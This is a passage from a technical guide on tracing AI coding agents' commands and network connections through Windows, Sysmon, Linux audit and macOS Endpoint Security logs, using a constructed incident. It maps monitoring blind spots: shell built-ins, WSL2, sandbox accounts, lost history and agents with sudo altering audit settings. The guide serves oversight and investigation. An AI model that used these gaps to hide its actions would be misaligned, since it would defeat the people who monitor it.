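If the administrators had also configured version 7, PowerShell would have logged the script's text. PowerShell may split a long script across several 4104 events. These events all have the same script block ID, and each includes its part number and the total number of parts. The following constructed entries, with shortened IDs, show how test-and-post.ps1 would appear in the PowerShellCore/Operational log if it were long enough to need three events.

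| Field | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (UTC) | 09:14:08.104 | 09:14:08.105 | 09:14:08.106 |
| Computer | WS-042 | WS-042 | WS-042 |
| Process ID, in the event's header | 12048 | 12048 | 12048 |
| User ID, in the event's header | S-1-5-21-…-1187 | S-1-5-21-…-1187 | S-1-5-21-…-1187 |
| ScriptBlockId | 5e0c…91b7 | 5e0c…91b7 | 5e0c…91b7 |
| MessageNumber | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| MessageTotal | 3 | 3 | 3 |
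| Path | C:\src\billing\test-and-post.ps1 | C:\src\billing\test-and-post.ps1 | C:\src\billing\test-and-post.ps1 |
| ScriptBlockText | Code that prepares the tests | Code that runs them | Code that posts the result |

To rebuild the script, an analyst selects the events with that ScriptBlockId, sorts them by MessageNumber and joins their text without adding anything between the parts. If she has only parts 1 and 3, the total shows that one is missing. She should rebuild the script before searching it, because a break can fall in the middle of a search term. The ID belongs to one compiled block, so to find other runs of the same script she needs to search for its path or a distinctive line of code.

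Event 4104 contains neither the logon ID nor the parent process. Perez recommends using its time and user to find the matching event 4688 or Sysmon event 1, then following the logon ID in that entry to the sign-in. The process ID in the header makes the match more reliable. Here, process ID 12048 at 09:14:08 matches Sysmon's record of pwsh.exe at 09:14:07, which lists agent.exe as the parent. A search of the Security log needs the same ID in hexadecimal, 0x2f10.

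The time still matters, because Alice's own PowerShell has the same process ID from 15:40 onwards.

These records trace the code to agent.exe but don't identify who wrote the code. Event 4104 contains the same text whether Alice wrote test-and-post.ps1 months ago or the model generated it that morning.

### Open shells and built-in commands

When a harness keeps a shell open, the shell has only one process event of its own, however many commands it runs. The harness sends the commands through standard input, the channel on which a program receives text, and Windows doesn't log that text.

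PowerShell compiles each command as it arrives, so script block logging can record every command. The older Windows shell, cmd.exe, has no comparable log. Neither does Bash, a common Linux shell that many Windows developers use through Git Bash.

Commands built into the shell cause a related gap because they run without starting a new process. When a user types `del results.xml` into cmd.exe, cmd.exe deletes the file itself. Bash also handles `cd` and `echo` internally, and `echo` can overwrite a file if the user redirects its output there. Most of PowerShell's own commands also run inside the PowerShell process.

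The evidence for a deletion depends on the command and how the harness runs it. The table assumes that administrators have turned on process auditing, command-line logging and script block logging.

| Command | Harness starts a new shell for it | Harness uses a shell that is already open |
|---|---|---|
| `del results.xml` in cmd.exe | Event 4688 for cmd.exe, with the command in its command line | No event |
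| `rm results.xml` in Git Bash | Events 4688 for bash.exe and rm.exe | Event 4688 for rm.exe |
| `Remove-Item results.xml` in PowerShell | Event 4688 for PowerShell and event 4104 | Event 4104 |

Git Bash leaves more evidence of file deletions than cmd.exe because its `rm` is a separate program. Anthropic says Claude Code's Bash tool runs each command in its own process. A built-in command should therefore at least leave a record of the shell that ran it.

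### Which shell each agent uses

Investigators of older incidents should check which version of Claude Code was in use, because the way it runs commands on Windows changed during 2026. Before version 2.1.84, it ran them through Git Bash, where script block logging could not record them. Anthropic introduced the PowerShell tool in that version as an opt-in preview. By the end of April, Claude Code no longer required Git for Windows and used PowerShell when Bash was absent.

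Claude Code now usually runs commands on Windows in PowerShell. It enables the PowerShell tool automatically on machines without Git Bash. On machines with Git Bash, the tool is on by default for people who sign in through Anthropic accounts, but those who use the model through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry have to enable it. Claude Code looks for pwsh.exe first and falls back to powershell.exe. If Git Bash is present, the model can still use it for scripts written for Unix-like systems, so one agent session may run commands in both shells.

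Claude Code starts PowerShell with `-ExecutionPolicy Bypass`, an option that lets scripts run despite the machine's default restrictions. Attackers often use the same option, so security staff may treat it as a warning sign, but it also appears during ordinary use of Claude Code.

Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, also favours PowerShell 7. GitHub lists PowerShell 6 or higher as a requirement on Windows, but a later change lets the agent fall back to powershell.exe when pwsh.exe is unavailable, according to *npm @github/copilot 1.0.45* (2026), a copy of the release notes dated 11 May.

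OpenAI's Codex can run directly on Windows or inside Windows Subsystem for Linux 2 (WSL2), which runs Linux on a Windows machine. OpenAI's *Windows* doesn't name the shell that Codex uses when it runs directly on Windows, so an investigator should take the shell's name from the process record. Under WSL2, Codex uses Linux tools, and neither PowerShell's logs nor event 4688 records commands run there.

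| Agent | Shell on Windows | Where script block logging could record its commands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, PowerShell tool | PowerShell 7, or 5.1 if 7 is absent | The log of whichever version ran |
| Claude Code, Bash tool | Git Bash | Nowhere, unless a command starts PowerShell |
| Copilot CLI | PowerShell 7, or 5.1 if 7 is absent | The log of whichever version ran |
| Codex directly on Windows | Not named in OpenAI's guide | Depends on the program in the process record |
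| Codex in WSL2 | A Linux shell | Nowhere on the Windows side |

Module logging and transcription both record only commands that PowerShell runs. Installing PowerShell 7 can move an agent's commands from a log that administrators have configured to one they haven't, even if the agent itself doesn't change.

A search by user can also miss commands run by Codex. Its preferred Windows sandbox, which restricts what the agent's commands can do, runs them under dedicated accounts with fewer privileges. PowerShell's events would then contain the SID of a sandbox account, so a filter for Alice's SID would exclude them. The fallback sandbox uses a restricted token derived from Alice's own, so her SID would still appear.

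Some investigators also check the history file in which PowerShell saves commands typed at its prompt. GitHub (2026) states that Copilot CLI keeps its commands out of the PowerShell and Bash history files. A command that appears in event 4104 but not in Alice's history may therefore have come from an agent, but this is weak evidence because the history file also omits commands run from scripts.

### Python, Node.js and Git Bash scripts

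Windows has no equivalent of event 4104 for Python or Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. If the constructed agent had written its script in Python, event 4688 would show python.exe, its parent and a command line such as `python.exe test_and_post.py`, but Windows would not record the script's contents. As with PowerShell, later process records would cover only the programs the script started.

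Python accepts code directly after the option `-c`, and Node.js after `-e`, so the command-line field in event 4688 or Sysmon event 1 would contain a short piece of code in full. But an agent can just as easily save the code to a file or send it through standard input, and then the command line doesn't include it.

Git Bash activity is recorded similarly. If a harness runs `bash.exe -c` with a command, the process record contains that command. If it runs a script file, the record contains the file's name, and an analyst can reconstruct part of the script from the separate programs it started. For the rest, she needs a copy of the file as it was when it ran, perhaps from version control or the agent's own record of its edits.

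### The Antimalware Scan Interface

PowerShell also passes script text to antivirus software through the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI), a part of Windows that connects programs to whichever scanner is installed. The scanner can block the script before it runs. Perez points out that AMSI keeps no historical record. If the scanner found nothing wrong with test-and-post.ps1, an investigator cannot look up the script in AMSI afterwards.

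A security product that receives script text through AMSI may keep its own records. Antivirus software commonly logs what it blocks, and some EDR products store the script text. How much they store, and for how long, depends on the product and its settings.

The scanner checks for malicious code, but an agent can cause harm with ordinary code. Invoke-RestMethod, for example, is a standard way to send data to a website. If the constructed agent used it to post confidential results to the wrong address, the scanner would be unlikely to flag the command, and an investigator might find no detection.

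## Network connections and name lookups on Windows

The process and script records trace test-and-post.ps1 to agent.exe, but they don't show that PowerShell contacted reports.example.com. Windows can record that connection in the Security log as event 5156, which includes the process and the destination address but not Alice's name or the site's name. Sysmon can record both names. All of these records are off by default.

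### Event 5156, field by field

The Windows Filtering Platform is the part of Windows that allows or blocks network traffic. Security products use it to monitor and control connections. When it allows a connection, Windows can write event 5156. The table shows the constructed entry for PowerShell posting the result, with field names from Microsoft's *5156(S): The Windows Filtering Platform has permitted a connection*.

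| Name in the XML | Value in the constructed example |
|---|---|
| TimeCreated | 2026-10-05 09:15:58 UTC |
| Computer | WS-042 |
| ProcessID | 12048 |
| Application | \device\harddiskvolume3\program files\powershell\7\pwsh.exe |
| Direction | %%14593 (outbound) |
| SourceAddress, SourcePort | 10.20.4.42, 52144 |
| DestAddress, DestPort | 203.0.113.25, 443 |
| Protocol | 6 (TCP) |
| FilterRTID (the filter that allowed the connection) | 70318 |
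| LayerName, LayerRTID | %%14611 (connect), 48 |
| RemoteUserID, RemoteMachineID | S-1-0-0, S-1-0-0 |

No field in the event identifies the local user. RemoteUserID refers to the other end of the connection, and here it holds S-1-0-0, an empty SID, as it does in Microsoft's sample. Many analysts will never see that field, because Event Viewer's General tab displays only 11 of the event's 13 values, according to EventSentry's *Event ID 5156*. It omits RemoteUserID and RemoteMachineID.

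The entry's header contains a second process ID. In Microsoft's sample, this ID is 4, which belongs to the Windows System process that wrote the entry. A search tool that extracts this ID instead of the ProcessID field would attribute every connection to Windows itself.

Event 5156 records that Windows permitted the connection, not that it succeeded. Windows makes this decision before the remote machine answers, so the entry could exist even if reports.example.com was down. The event also has no byte count, so it can't show whether PowerShell sent a short test report or a large database.

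### Default setting and volume

Windows doesn't write event 5156 until an administrator turns on success auditing for a subcategory named Filtering Platform Connection. Elastic gives a command that turns on both successes and failures:

`auditpol.exe /set /subcategory:"Filtering Platform Connection" /success:enable /failure:enable`

The failure setting produces event 5157 when Windows blocks a connection. The success setting also produces other events, including 5154, which records a program starting to listen for incoming connections. A coding agent could trigger event 5154 by starting a local web server to test a page.

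Microsoft's table of audit recommendations advises auditing process creation, but it leaves the Filtering Platform Connection subcategory blank in its default, baseline and stronger columns, which the legend defines as no recommendation. Microsoft's *Audit Filtering Platform Connection* recommends auditing blocked connections on workstations, but auditing permitted ones only on high-value computers where someone needs to monitor traffic with untrusted addresses. An employer who followed that page on ordinary workstations would record the agent's blocked connections but not its permitted ones.

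The reason is volume. Microsoft warns that success auditing typically produces a very high number of events, roughly one for every connection. A post in the Google Cloud Community estimates that events 5156 and 5157 from a network of 500 endpoints amount to 2.5 to 10 GB a day, or about 5 to 20 MB per machine. The post recommends discarding both events at the central collector and says this would cut Security log volume by 40–70% without affecting detection, because firewall logs already contain the same information.

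That is poor advice for attribution, because a firewall elsewhere on the network can record that WS-042 contacted 203.0.113.25 but normally can't identify whether pwsh.exe or Alice's browser opened the connection. However, if the events are kept and make up 40–70% of a fixed-size log, the log reaches back only 30–60% as far as it would without them. Turning on event 5156 without enlarging the log could therefore cause Windows to overwrite the 4688 entries that an investigator needs to interpret the 5156 entries.

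### From the connection to Alice's account

Event 5156 leads to Alice only through event 4688, which records process starts. In the constructed example, an investigator would take these steps:

1. Convert the process ID. Event 5156 gives 12048, which is 0x2f10 in hexadecimal.
2. Search the Security log on WS-042 for 4688 entries in which NewProcessId is 0x2f10, and take the latest one before 09:15:58. It is the entry from 09:14:07.
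3. Compare the programs. Both entries point to pwsh.exe, although event 5156 gives the disk as `\device\harddiskvolume3` and event 4688 gives it as `C:`. Microsoft suggests the `list volume` command in the diskpart utility for matching the two.
4. Read the creator and account from the 4688 entry. The creator is 0x1a2c, agent.exe, and the account is CONTOSO\alice with logon ID 0x5f3a1.

Microsoft's page describes the process ID as hexadecimal, but the value in its sample, 4556, lacks the usual 0x prefix and is probably decimal. Windows process IDs are in practice multiples of four, and 4556 is a multiple of four only if read as decimal. An investigator who read a logged ID of 12048 as hexadecimal would look for process 73800, which would either be missing or be the wrong program.

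The second step checks the time because Alice's own PowerShell has the same process ID from 15:40 onwards. A connection at 15:45 would belong to her process, not the agent's.

### Sysmon events 3 and 22

Sysmon, Microsoft's more detailed activity logger, records connections as event 3 and name lookups as event 22. A lookup is a request to the Domain Name System (DNS) for a name's address. These constructed entries cover the same moment as the 5156 entry.

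| Field | Event 3, connection | Event 22, lookup |
|---|---|---|
| UtcTime | 2026-10-05 09:15:58.214 | 2026-10-05 09:15:58.171 |
| ProcessGuid | {7d3c1b52-6a5f-6ac3-9c04-000000002300} | The same |
| ProcessId | 12048 | 12048 |
| Image | C:\Program Files\PowerShell\7\pwsh.exe | The same |
| User | CONTOSO\alice | CONTOSO\alice |
| Destination or query | DestinationIp: 203.0.113.25; DestinationPort: 443 | QueryName: reports.example.com |
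| Name or answer | DestinationHostname: edge-17.cdn.example.net | QueryResults: ::ffff:203.0.113.25; |

Windows event 5156 records both the process and the address it connected to, so Perez's claim that native Windows logging offers no reliable way to track this is too strong. Sysmon's event 3 is easier to use because it gives the account directly, and its ProcessGuid identifies one process start even after Windows has reused process ID 12048. Event 3 doesn't include the parent process, so the investigator still has to follow the ProcessGuid to event 1 to find agent.exe.

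Sysmon fills in the DestinationHostname in event 3 by looking up the destination address, so the name may differ from the one PowerShell requested. The lookup uses a function that Microsoft's *getnameinfo function (ws2tcpip.h)* describes as translating an address into a host name. techbrunch's *Sysmon Events*, a copy of material from the community guide to Sysmon, warns that the result is often empty or the name of a content delivery network, a company that serves many customers' websites from shared machines. Searching the constructed event 3 entry for reports.example.com would find nothing. Perez turns these reverse lookups off in his sample configuration.

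Event 22 contains the name the program looked up and the addresses it received. Sysmon writes it whether the lookup succeeds or fails, and even if Windows had the answer cached. But Sysmon can record only lookups that go through Windows' own DNS functions, so a program that resolves names itself, as some browsers do, leaves no event 22. EventSentry's *Event ID 22* includes a User field, but techbrunch's older list of fields does not, so an older installation may not record the account.

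A lookup is weaker evidence than a connection, because a program can look up a name and never contact the site. Together, the two events are good evidence that the process contacted reports.example.com, because the same process looked up that name, received 203.0.113.25 and connected to that address less than a tenth of a second later.

By default, Sysmon logs neither network connections (event 3) nor DNS lookups (event 22). Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* explains that event 3 is off because of its volume and advises administrators to enable it selectively. Stevens (2019), in *Sysmon Version 10*, found that event 22 needs a configuration file and published a short one that logs every lookup. He also noticed that the file must use the tag `DnsQuery`, although Sysmon's documentation spelled it `DNSQuery`. Russinovich and Garnier still list it as `DNSQuery`.

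Sysmon's configuration determines which of an agent's connections it records. Perez's sample includes connections by any program on common web and remote-access ports, such as 443, and every connection by certain programs that attackers often misuse, among them powershell.exe (PowerShell 5.1). That list of programs omits pwsh.exe (PowerShell 7), Python, Node.js and Git Bash. Sysmon would record the connection in the constructed example because it uses port 443. If the reporting site used port 8443 instead, Sysmon would record the connection from PowerShell 5.1 but not from PowerShell 7.

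To reduce the noise from ordinary web traffic, Perez suggests exclusions that require two conditions, such as a browser's full path and its parent's full path. His example tests a ParentImage field, but Russinovich and Garnier state that rules use the event's own field names, and EventSentry's *Event ID 3* lists no such field. He also suggests combining the program's path with the user, which does fit the event's fields. But this can't distinguish Alice from an agent running under her account, so a rule that excludes pwsh.exe for CONTOSO\alice would remove events from both.

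Perez finds event 22 so noisy on client machines that he prefers to monitor lookups on the network, though he points out that network records don't show which process made a lookup. Those records may be enough to detect a dangerous site, but tracing a lookup to an agent requires knowing the process. Event 22 is therefore worth collecting on machines where agents run, despite the noise.

### The DNS Client and Windows Firewall logs

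Two other Windows logs help on machines without Sysmon. The DNS Client operational log, at Microsoft-Windows-DNS-Client/Operational in Event Viewer, records lookups that Windows handles. It is off by default, but an administrator can turn it on there. Trend Micro lists event 3008 as the log's record of a DNS query. The event contains the name looked up and the answer, and its header contains the process ID and the user's SID. That process ID can belong to a Windows service that made the lookup for another program, so it needs checking against event 4688.

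The Windows Firewall log is a text file, pfirewall.log, normally in `%systemroot%\System32\LogFiles\Firewall`. By default, it records neither dropped packets nor successful connections. Once administrators enable logging, each line gives addresses, ports and whether the firewall allowed the traffic. Recent Windows versions add a process ID as the last column, and the file's header line shows whether a particular copy has it. The "path" column gives the direction of the traffic, not the location of a program. The file uses local time by default, so an investigator in Berlin would find the constructed connection at 11:15:58.

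| Record | Default | Process | Local user | Host name or address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 5156 | Off | ID and program | No | Address |
| Sysmon event 3 | Off | ID, GUID and program | Yes | Address, and a reverse-lookup name that may be missing or wrong |
| Sysmon event 22 | Off | ID, GUID and program | Yes, in current versions | Name requested and addresses returned |
| DNS Client log, event 3008 | Off | ID in the header | SID in the header | Name requested and addresses returned |
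| Windows Firewall log | Off | ID in recent versions only | No | Address |

If only one of these can be enabled, Sysmon event 3 is the best choice for connections because it records the account itself. Event 22 adds the site's name. On a machine without Sysmon, event 5156 and the DNS Client log provide most of the same evidence, but they require matching process IDs by hand.

### Traffic to the model's provider and traffic from commands

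The harness contacts the model's provider each time it needs another reply, while the commands and tools the agent runs contact other hosts. The constructed run includes one connection of each kind. The provider's address is invented too.

| Time (UTC) | Process | Site | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | agent.exe (6700) | model.example.net | Send Alice's request and receive the tool call |
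| 09:15:58 | pwsh.exe (12048) | reports.example.com | Post the test result |

The connection to the provider is good evidence that the agent was running but weak evidence of a conversation, because a harness may also contact its provider to check for updates or sign in. The number of connections does not equal the number of replies, because programs often send many requests over one open connection. When PowerShell finishes and agent.exe returns the output to the model, there may therefore be no new entry. An agent whose model runs on the workstation needs no connection to an outside provider.

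Provider traffic also matters when investigators need to know whether confidential data left the machine. If the agent opened a customer list, the harness would send the list to the provider as part of the conversation, even if no command contacted any other site. The network records would show only a routine connection from agent.exe.

The connection from pwsh.exe is better evidence of a particular action, since that process descends from agent.exe and the connection's time fits the script. It still doesn't prove that the posting command opened the connection, because Alice's tests might contact the same site. If they do, an investigator would need the script's text or event 4103, PowerShell's record of commands and their parameter values, to tell the two apart.

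The program alone isn't enough to identify the kind of traffic a connection carried. A harness can fetch a web page or contact a remote MCP server itself, in which case the connection comes from agent.exe. A test script can call the model's provider from pwsh.exe. The destination is usually enough to identify the traffic. It may not be when Claude Code users reach the model through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, because those cloud companies also run many unrelated services. Some web searches run on the provider's servers, so the sites they visit don't appear in the workstation's logs.

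As with PowerShell's events, a search for CONTOSO\alice misses commands that run under a separate sandbox account, though it would still find the harness's traffic in Sysmon's event 3. Administrators can apply separate firewall rules to the sandbox account.

### What the network records leave out

None of these logs contains what a program sent or received, whether or not the connection was encrypted. Network equipment can sometimes capture content, but with HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, normally only the addresses and the site's name are readable. Most encrypted connections begin by sending the name unencrypted, in a field called Server Name Indication. The path of the page and the posted result stay encrypted unless the employer decrypts the traffic at a proxy it controls. Without such a proxy, the content has to come from the workstation, perhaps from event 4103, or from the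 site that received it.

Thousands of sites may share one address. If reports.example.com uses a content delivery network, 203.0.113.25 could also serve a newspaper and a file-sharing service. Event 22 usually resolves this by showing which name pwsh.exe looked up, unless the same process looked up two names and received the same address for both. Objective Development's *Little Snitch 6 Help*, the manual for a macOS firewall, describes how the firewall is left with a set of possible names in this situation when the readable server name is also missing or encrypted. An investigator on Windows would have the same problem and should report all of the names instead of choosing the most suspicious.

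A proxy is a server that makes connections for other machines. If WS-042 had to use one, event 5156 and Sysmon event 3 would show pwsh.exe connecting to the proxy, and the entries would look the same whichever site it was reaching. The workstation might not look up reports.example.com either, because the proxy can do that itself. The proxy's own log would probably contain the site and perhaps Alice's account, but not the process. The source port can link the logged request to the process. If the proxy logged a request from 10.20.4.42, port 52144, at 09:15:58, that request would match the constructed 5156 entry, which names pwsh.exe. Not every proxy records the source port, and without it the investigator has only the machine and the time, which may fit several programs.

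Connections are even harder to attribute when an agent works in the browser that the user already has open. Chrome makes its network connections from a process that all the tabs in a profile share, and it can send many requests to a site over one connection. If Alice reads a page on the company's expense system while an agent submits a form there in another tab, both requests may travel over the same connection, which has one process ID, one account and one destination. Neither Sysmon nor event 5156 can then tell the requests apart. An agent that starts its own browser is easier to trace, because that browser's process lineage leads back to the harness.

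## The corresponding records on macOS and Linux

If Alice worked on Linux or a Mac, her agent's commands would still run under her account, but the records would differ. The Linux audit system can log command lines and connections once an administrator has written rules for them. macOS passes similar information about processes to security software but doesn't save it. Neither system has a general counterpart to event 4104, the Windows record of a PowerShell script's text. PowerShell 7 can log script text on both, but agents on these systems mostly use Bash or zsh, which don't have this feature.

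### Linux audit rules

In the audit system, the kernel, the core of Linux, checks what programs do against a list of rules. A background program, auditd, writes the matching events to `/var/log/audit/audit.log`.

Whether auditd is installed by default depends on the distribution. Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) has included the audit package in default installations since version 7. Sample output for RHEL 10 on STIG Viewer (2026), a site that republishes US Defense Department configuration guides, shows auditd's preset as "enabled", so it normally starts at boot. On Debian and Ubuntu, administrators generally have to install the package themselves. The Debian command is `apt install auditd` (wiki.rockstable.it, a personal wiki).

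On Linux, auditd logs an ordinary program launch only if a rule requires it. Programs are started through execve, which is a system call, or request to the kernel. According to Grubb's *audit.rules(7)* (2023), a manual page for the audit system, only certain "hard wired" events, such as sign-ins, reach the log without a rule. Commands run through sudo, which gives them administrator rights, are a partial exception, because on RHEL sudo itself reports each one to the audit system.

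Grubb's *auditctl(8)* (2023) describes another obstacle, the rule `-a never,task`, which many systems include by default. It makes every new process skip the audit rules to save a little processing time, so an execve rule produces no records while it is in force. To remove the `never,task` rule, an administrator deletes 10-no-audit.rules and adds 10-base-config.rules to the rules folder. The command `auditctl -l` lists the rules in force.

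This rule records launches by people who have signed in:

`-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve -F auid>=1000 -F auid!=unset -k exec`

The first part makes the kernel write a record when the call finishes. `arch=b64` selects 64-bit calls, and a second rule with `b32` covers 32-bit programs, whose call numbers can differ. The `auid` conditions leave out system services, since ordinary accounts usually start at number 1000. `-k exec` adds a searchable label. A few programs start others through a related call, `execveat`, which administrators can add after `-S`. The rule lasts until the next restart unless the administrator saves it in `/etc/audit/rules.d/`.

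The kernel checks such rules on every system call by every program, so Grubb advises combining them where possible. The kernel also acts on the first rule that matches, so an earlier `never` rule for the agent's program would silently exclude it.

### An execve event for the agent's command

Suppose WS-042 ran Linux and the harness were a program called agent. The harness starts Bash with a script that runs the tests and then posts the result with curl, a common program for web requests. The constructed entry below omits some fields and the PATH records, which list the files involved.

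```
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1791191647.312:48211): arch=c000003e syscall=59
  success=yes exit=0 ppid=6700 pid=12048 auid=1001 uid=1001 tty=pts1
  ses=4 comm="bash" exe="/usr/bin/bash" key="exec"
type=EXECVE msg=audit(1791191647.312:48211): argc=2 a0="bash"
  a1="./test-and-post.sh"
type=CWD msg=audit(1791191647.312:48211): cwd="/home/alice/src/billing"
type=PROCTITLE msg=audit(1791191647.312:48211):
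  proctitle=62617368002E2F746573742D616E642D706F73742E7368
```

The four records share a time and a serial number because they form one event. The time is given in seconds since the start of 1970 and corresponds to 09:14:07 UTC on 5 October 2026. Red Hat's *Chapter 11. Auditing the system* recommends using `ausearch -i` to translate the numbers.

The SYSCALL record identifies the process, the account and the program. It identifies the parent only by its process ID, 6700, whereas event 4688 on Windows also includes the parent program's name. To learn that process 6700 was the agent, the investigator has to find the agent's own execve event, which may be hours older or missing.

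EXECVE lists each of the command's arguments separately. The kernel writes an argument in hexadecimal if it contains a space or a quotation mark. This affects agents more than people because many harnesses pass the model's whole command to the shell as a single argument. For `bash -c "npm test"`, the log would contain `a2=6E706D2074657374`, and a text search for "npm test" would find nothing.

CWD shows which project's script Bash ran. PROCTITLE repeats the command line, here in hexadecimal. The kernel keeps only the first 128 bytes, though Red Hat describes PROCTITLE as the full command line. EXECVE is therefore the better record of a long command.

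A process ID is harder to interpret on Linux than on Windows because the same ID can refer to different programs over time. To start Bash, the harness makes a copy of itself with a new process ID, and the copy calls execve to replace itself with Bash. When Bash receives one simple command through `-c`, it often replaces itself with that program in the same way instead of starting another process. The log then has two execve events for one process ID, first for Bash and then for the program. An investigator can identify what process 12048 was at a given moment from its latest execve event before that moment.

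None of these records contains the text of test-and-post.sh. But Bash relies on separate programs for much of its work, so the script leaves more evidence than its PowerShell counterpart. curl would have its own execve event, with Bash as the parent. Bash also replaces variables with their values before it starts a program, so if the script took the address from a settings file and passed it to curl as an argument, curl's event would contain `https://reports.example.com/`. The event would also contain any password in the command.

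Commands built into Bash still leave no execve event.

### The login user ID

The `auid` field holds the login user ID, which Linux sets to the account number when someone signs in. Red Hat explains that every later process in the session inherits it, even after the user switches accounts. If the agent runs a command through sudo, the record shows `uid=0` (the administrator account) but still shows `auid=1001` (Alice). The Windows logon ID, by contrast, can change for a task that needs full privileges.

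Like the logon ID, auid links the agent's commands to Alice but doesn't distinguish them from her own, because the harness inherits the value from her session. The session number, `ses=4`, doesn't distinguish them either if she uses the agent and a terminal during the same sign-in.

Some of an agent's commands may not carry Alice's auid. System services have no auid, which appears in the log as 4294967295, according to Tenable's copy of the Defense Department's guide for RHEL 10. Docker normally starts containers (isolated environments for programs) from such a service. If the agent uses Docker to run the tests in a container, the processes inside have no auid, and the execve rule above would exclude them. An administrator who expects agents to use containers should drop the auid conditions and accept a larger log.

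An agent with unrestricted sudo rights can also interfere with the evidence. Changing a login user ID requires a special privilege that the administrator account has. Setting `--loginuid-immutable` prevents the change, though it causes problems in certain containers, according to *auditctl(8)*. The option `-e 2` locks the audit configuration until the next restart, and the log records any attempt to alter it. Entries can be missing even without tampering. By default, auditd stops logging when its disk is full, according to the Linux vendor SUSE. The command `auditctl -s` shows how many records the kernel has discarded because its queue overflowed.

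### Connection records

Programs open most network connections through a system call named connect, and a second rule can record it:

`-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S connect -F saddr_fam=2 -F auid>=1000 -F auid!=unset -k net`

The condition `saddr_fam=2` selects IPv4, the older form of internet address, and a similar rule with 10 selects IPv6. Without it, the log would fill with connections between programs on the same machine, which also use connect. The constructed event for curl would include these two records:

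```
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1791191758.214:48377): arch=c000003e syscall=42
  success=no exit=-115 ppid=12048 pid=12131 auid=1001 uid=1001
  comm="curl" exe="/usr/bin/curl" key="net"
type=SOCKADDR msg=audit(1791191758.214:48377):
  saddr=020001BBCB0071190000000000000000
```

SOCKADDR contains the destination in hexadecimal. After the address type, `01BB` is port 443 and `CB007119` is 203.0.113.25.

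`success=no` is misleading here. Like many programs, curl opens the connection in the background, so the kernel immediately returns code -115, "in progress". The audit system records any negative code as a failure. An investigator who filters for successful calls would therefore miss this connection, even though the result reached the site. Code -115 also doesn't prove that the site answered.

The event records an address but no site name, and the audit system has no counterpart to Sysmon's event 22, which records name lookups. Here, curl's execve event contains the name. If a Python script had opened the connection, the name might not appear anywhere in the audit log. The rule also misses some kinds of traffic that programs can send without calling connect, as well as requests they pass to the kernel through io_uring, a faster channel for which *audit.rules(7)* describes a separate list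 of rules.

### eBPF tools, Sysmon for Linux and shell history

The extended Berkeley Packet Filter, or eBPF, is a part of Linux that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. Such a program can collect details of each launch or connection as it happens, including the name of the parent process, which takes a second search to find in the audit system's records. The command-line tools execsnoop and tcpconnect display launches and connections live but don't save them unless someone redirects the output to a file. Falco, Tetragon and many EDR products run continuously and send what they collect to a log or a central service.

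Sysmon for Linux, Microsoft's version of its Windows tool, also uses eBPF. It writes to the ordinary system log and keeps the Windows event numbers, though Linux has no event 22. As on Windows, event 1 records the parent process, so the constructed entry would identify the agent directly. Sysmon is therefore easier to use for attribution than the audit log, especially for a company that already searches Sysmon events from Windows. Administrators have to install and configure it on each machine, and like the other eBPF tools, it has no record of anything that happened before it started.

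Bash saves a history of typed commands in `.bash_history` in the user's home folder, and zsh keeps a similar file. Both normally save only commands entered at an interactive prompt, and most harnesses start a shell without one. The file often has no timestamps, several open terminals can overwrite each other's entries, and Alice or the agent can edit it. On many systems, Bash also skips any command that begins with a space. As with PowerShell's history file, a command's absence is therefore weak evidence that an agent ran it, and its presence is only slightly better evidence that Alice typed it.

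### Endpoint Security and eslogger on macOS

On a Mac, details of new processes come from Endpoint Security, a framework through which macOS reports events to approved security software. Apple introduced it in macOS Catalina to replace several older mechanisms, so that security products no longer had to add their own code to the kernel. macOS sends these events live and does not store them, so if no program is receiving them when the agent starts Bash, they cannot be retrieved later.

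To receive the stream, developers need a special entitlement from Apple. Their software must also run as the administrator account and have Full Disk Access, permission to read protected files across the Mac, according to slides on Speaker Deck. Employers usually rely on a product that meets these conditions. Jamf's *Upgrade to Mac Endpoint Telemetry in the macOS Security Portal* (2025), for example, describes telemetry that comes mainly from Endpoint Security. A free alternative is osquery, a tool for querying the state of computers. It gained access to the events in version 5, according to Trail of Bits' *Announcing osquery 5* (2021).

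macOS also has its own command for the purpose, eslogger. It appeared in macOS Ventura with support for all 80 of the framework's notification events, according to Nonstrict's transcript of Apple's presentation. The command `sudo eslogger exec fork exit >>/tmp/proc.log` saves process starts and exits to a file. The constructed entry for the agent's command on a Mac would include these values:

| Field in eslogger's output | Value in the constructed example |
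|---|---|
| `process.executable.path` | /usr/local/bin/agent |
| `event.exec.target.executable.path` | /bin/bash |
| `event.exec.target.audit_token.pid` | 12048 |
| `event.exec.target.ppid` | 6700 |
| `event.exec.target.audit_token.auid` | 501 (alice) |
| `event.exec.args` | bash, ./test-and-post.sh |
| `event.exec.cwd.path` | /Users/alice/src/billing |
| `event.exec.target.responsible_audit_token.pid` | 5210 (Terminal) |

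macOS, like Linux, starts a program by replacing a copy of its parent, so the first field identifies the agent and gives the investigator the harness's path without a second search. The audit token also contains a version number that distinguishes two processes with the same ID, much as Sysmon's ProcessGuid does on Windows. The full event includes the program's environment variables, which can contain access keys, so the file needs protection.

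Apple's manual page *eslogger(1)* warns that the command's output can change in any release and that applications should not depend on it. The command suits an investigation or a test better than permanent monitoring of a company's Macs.

If someone runs eslogger in Terminal, Terminal needs Full Disk Access, and a coding agent that Alice starts in Terminal would get that access too. Administrators can avoid this by running eslogger as a background service and granting access to eslogger alone, which they can do remotely through device management.

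Apple is revising these permissions because of AI agents. The second beta of macOS 27.3 gives users clearer warnings about Full Disk Access and shows a menu-bar indicator when one app controls another through a separate override permission (Help Net Security, *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, 2026). Existing permissions remain valid, including those of agents that already have broad access. The public release was due in December 2026, according to International Business Times' *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*. Apple has offered exemptions to backup and assistive software, so administrators should test new monitoring tools on 27.3 before installing them.

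### OpenBSM and the unified log

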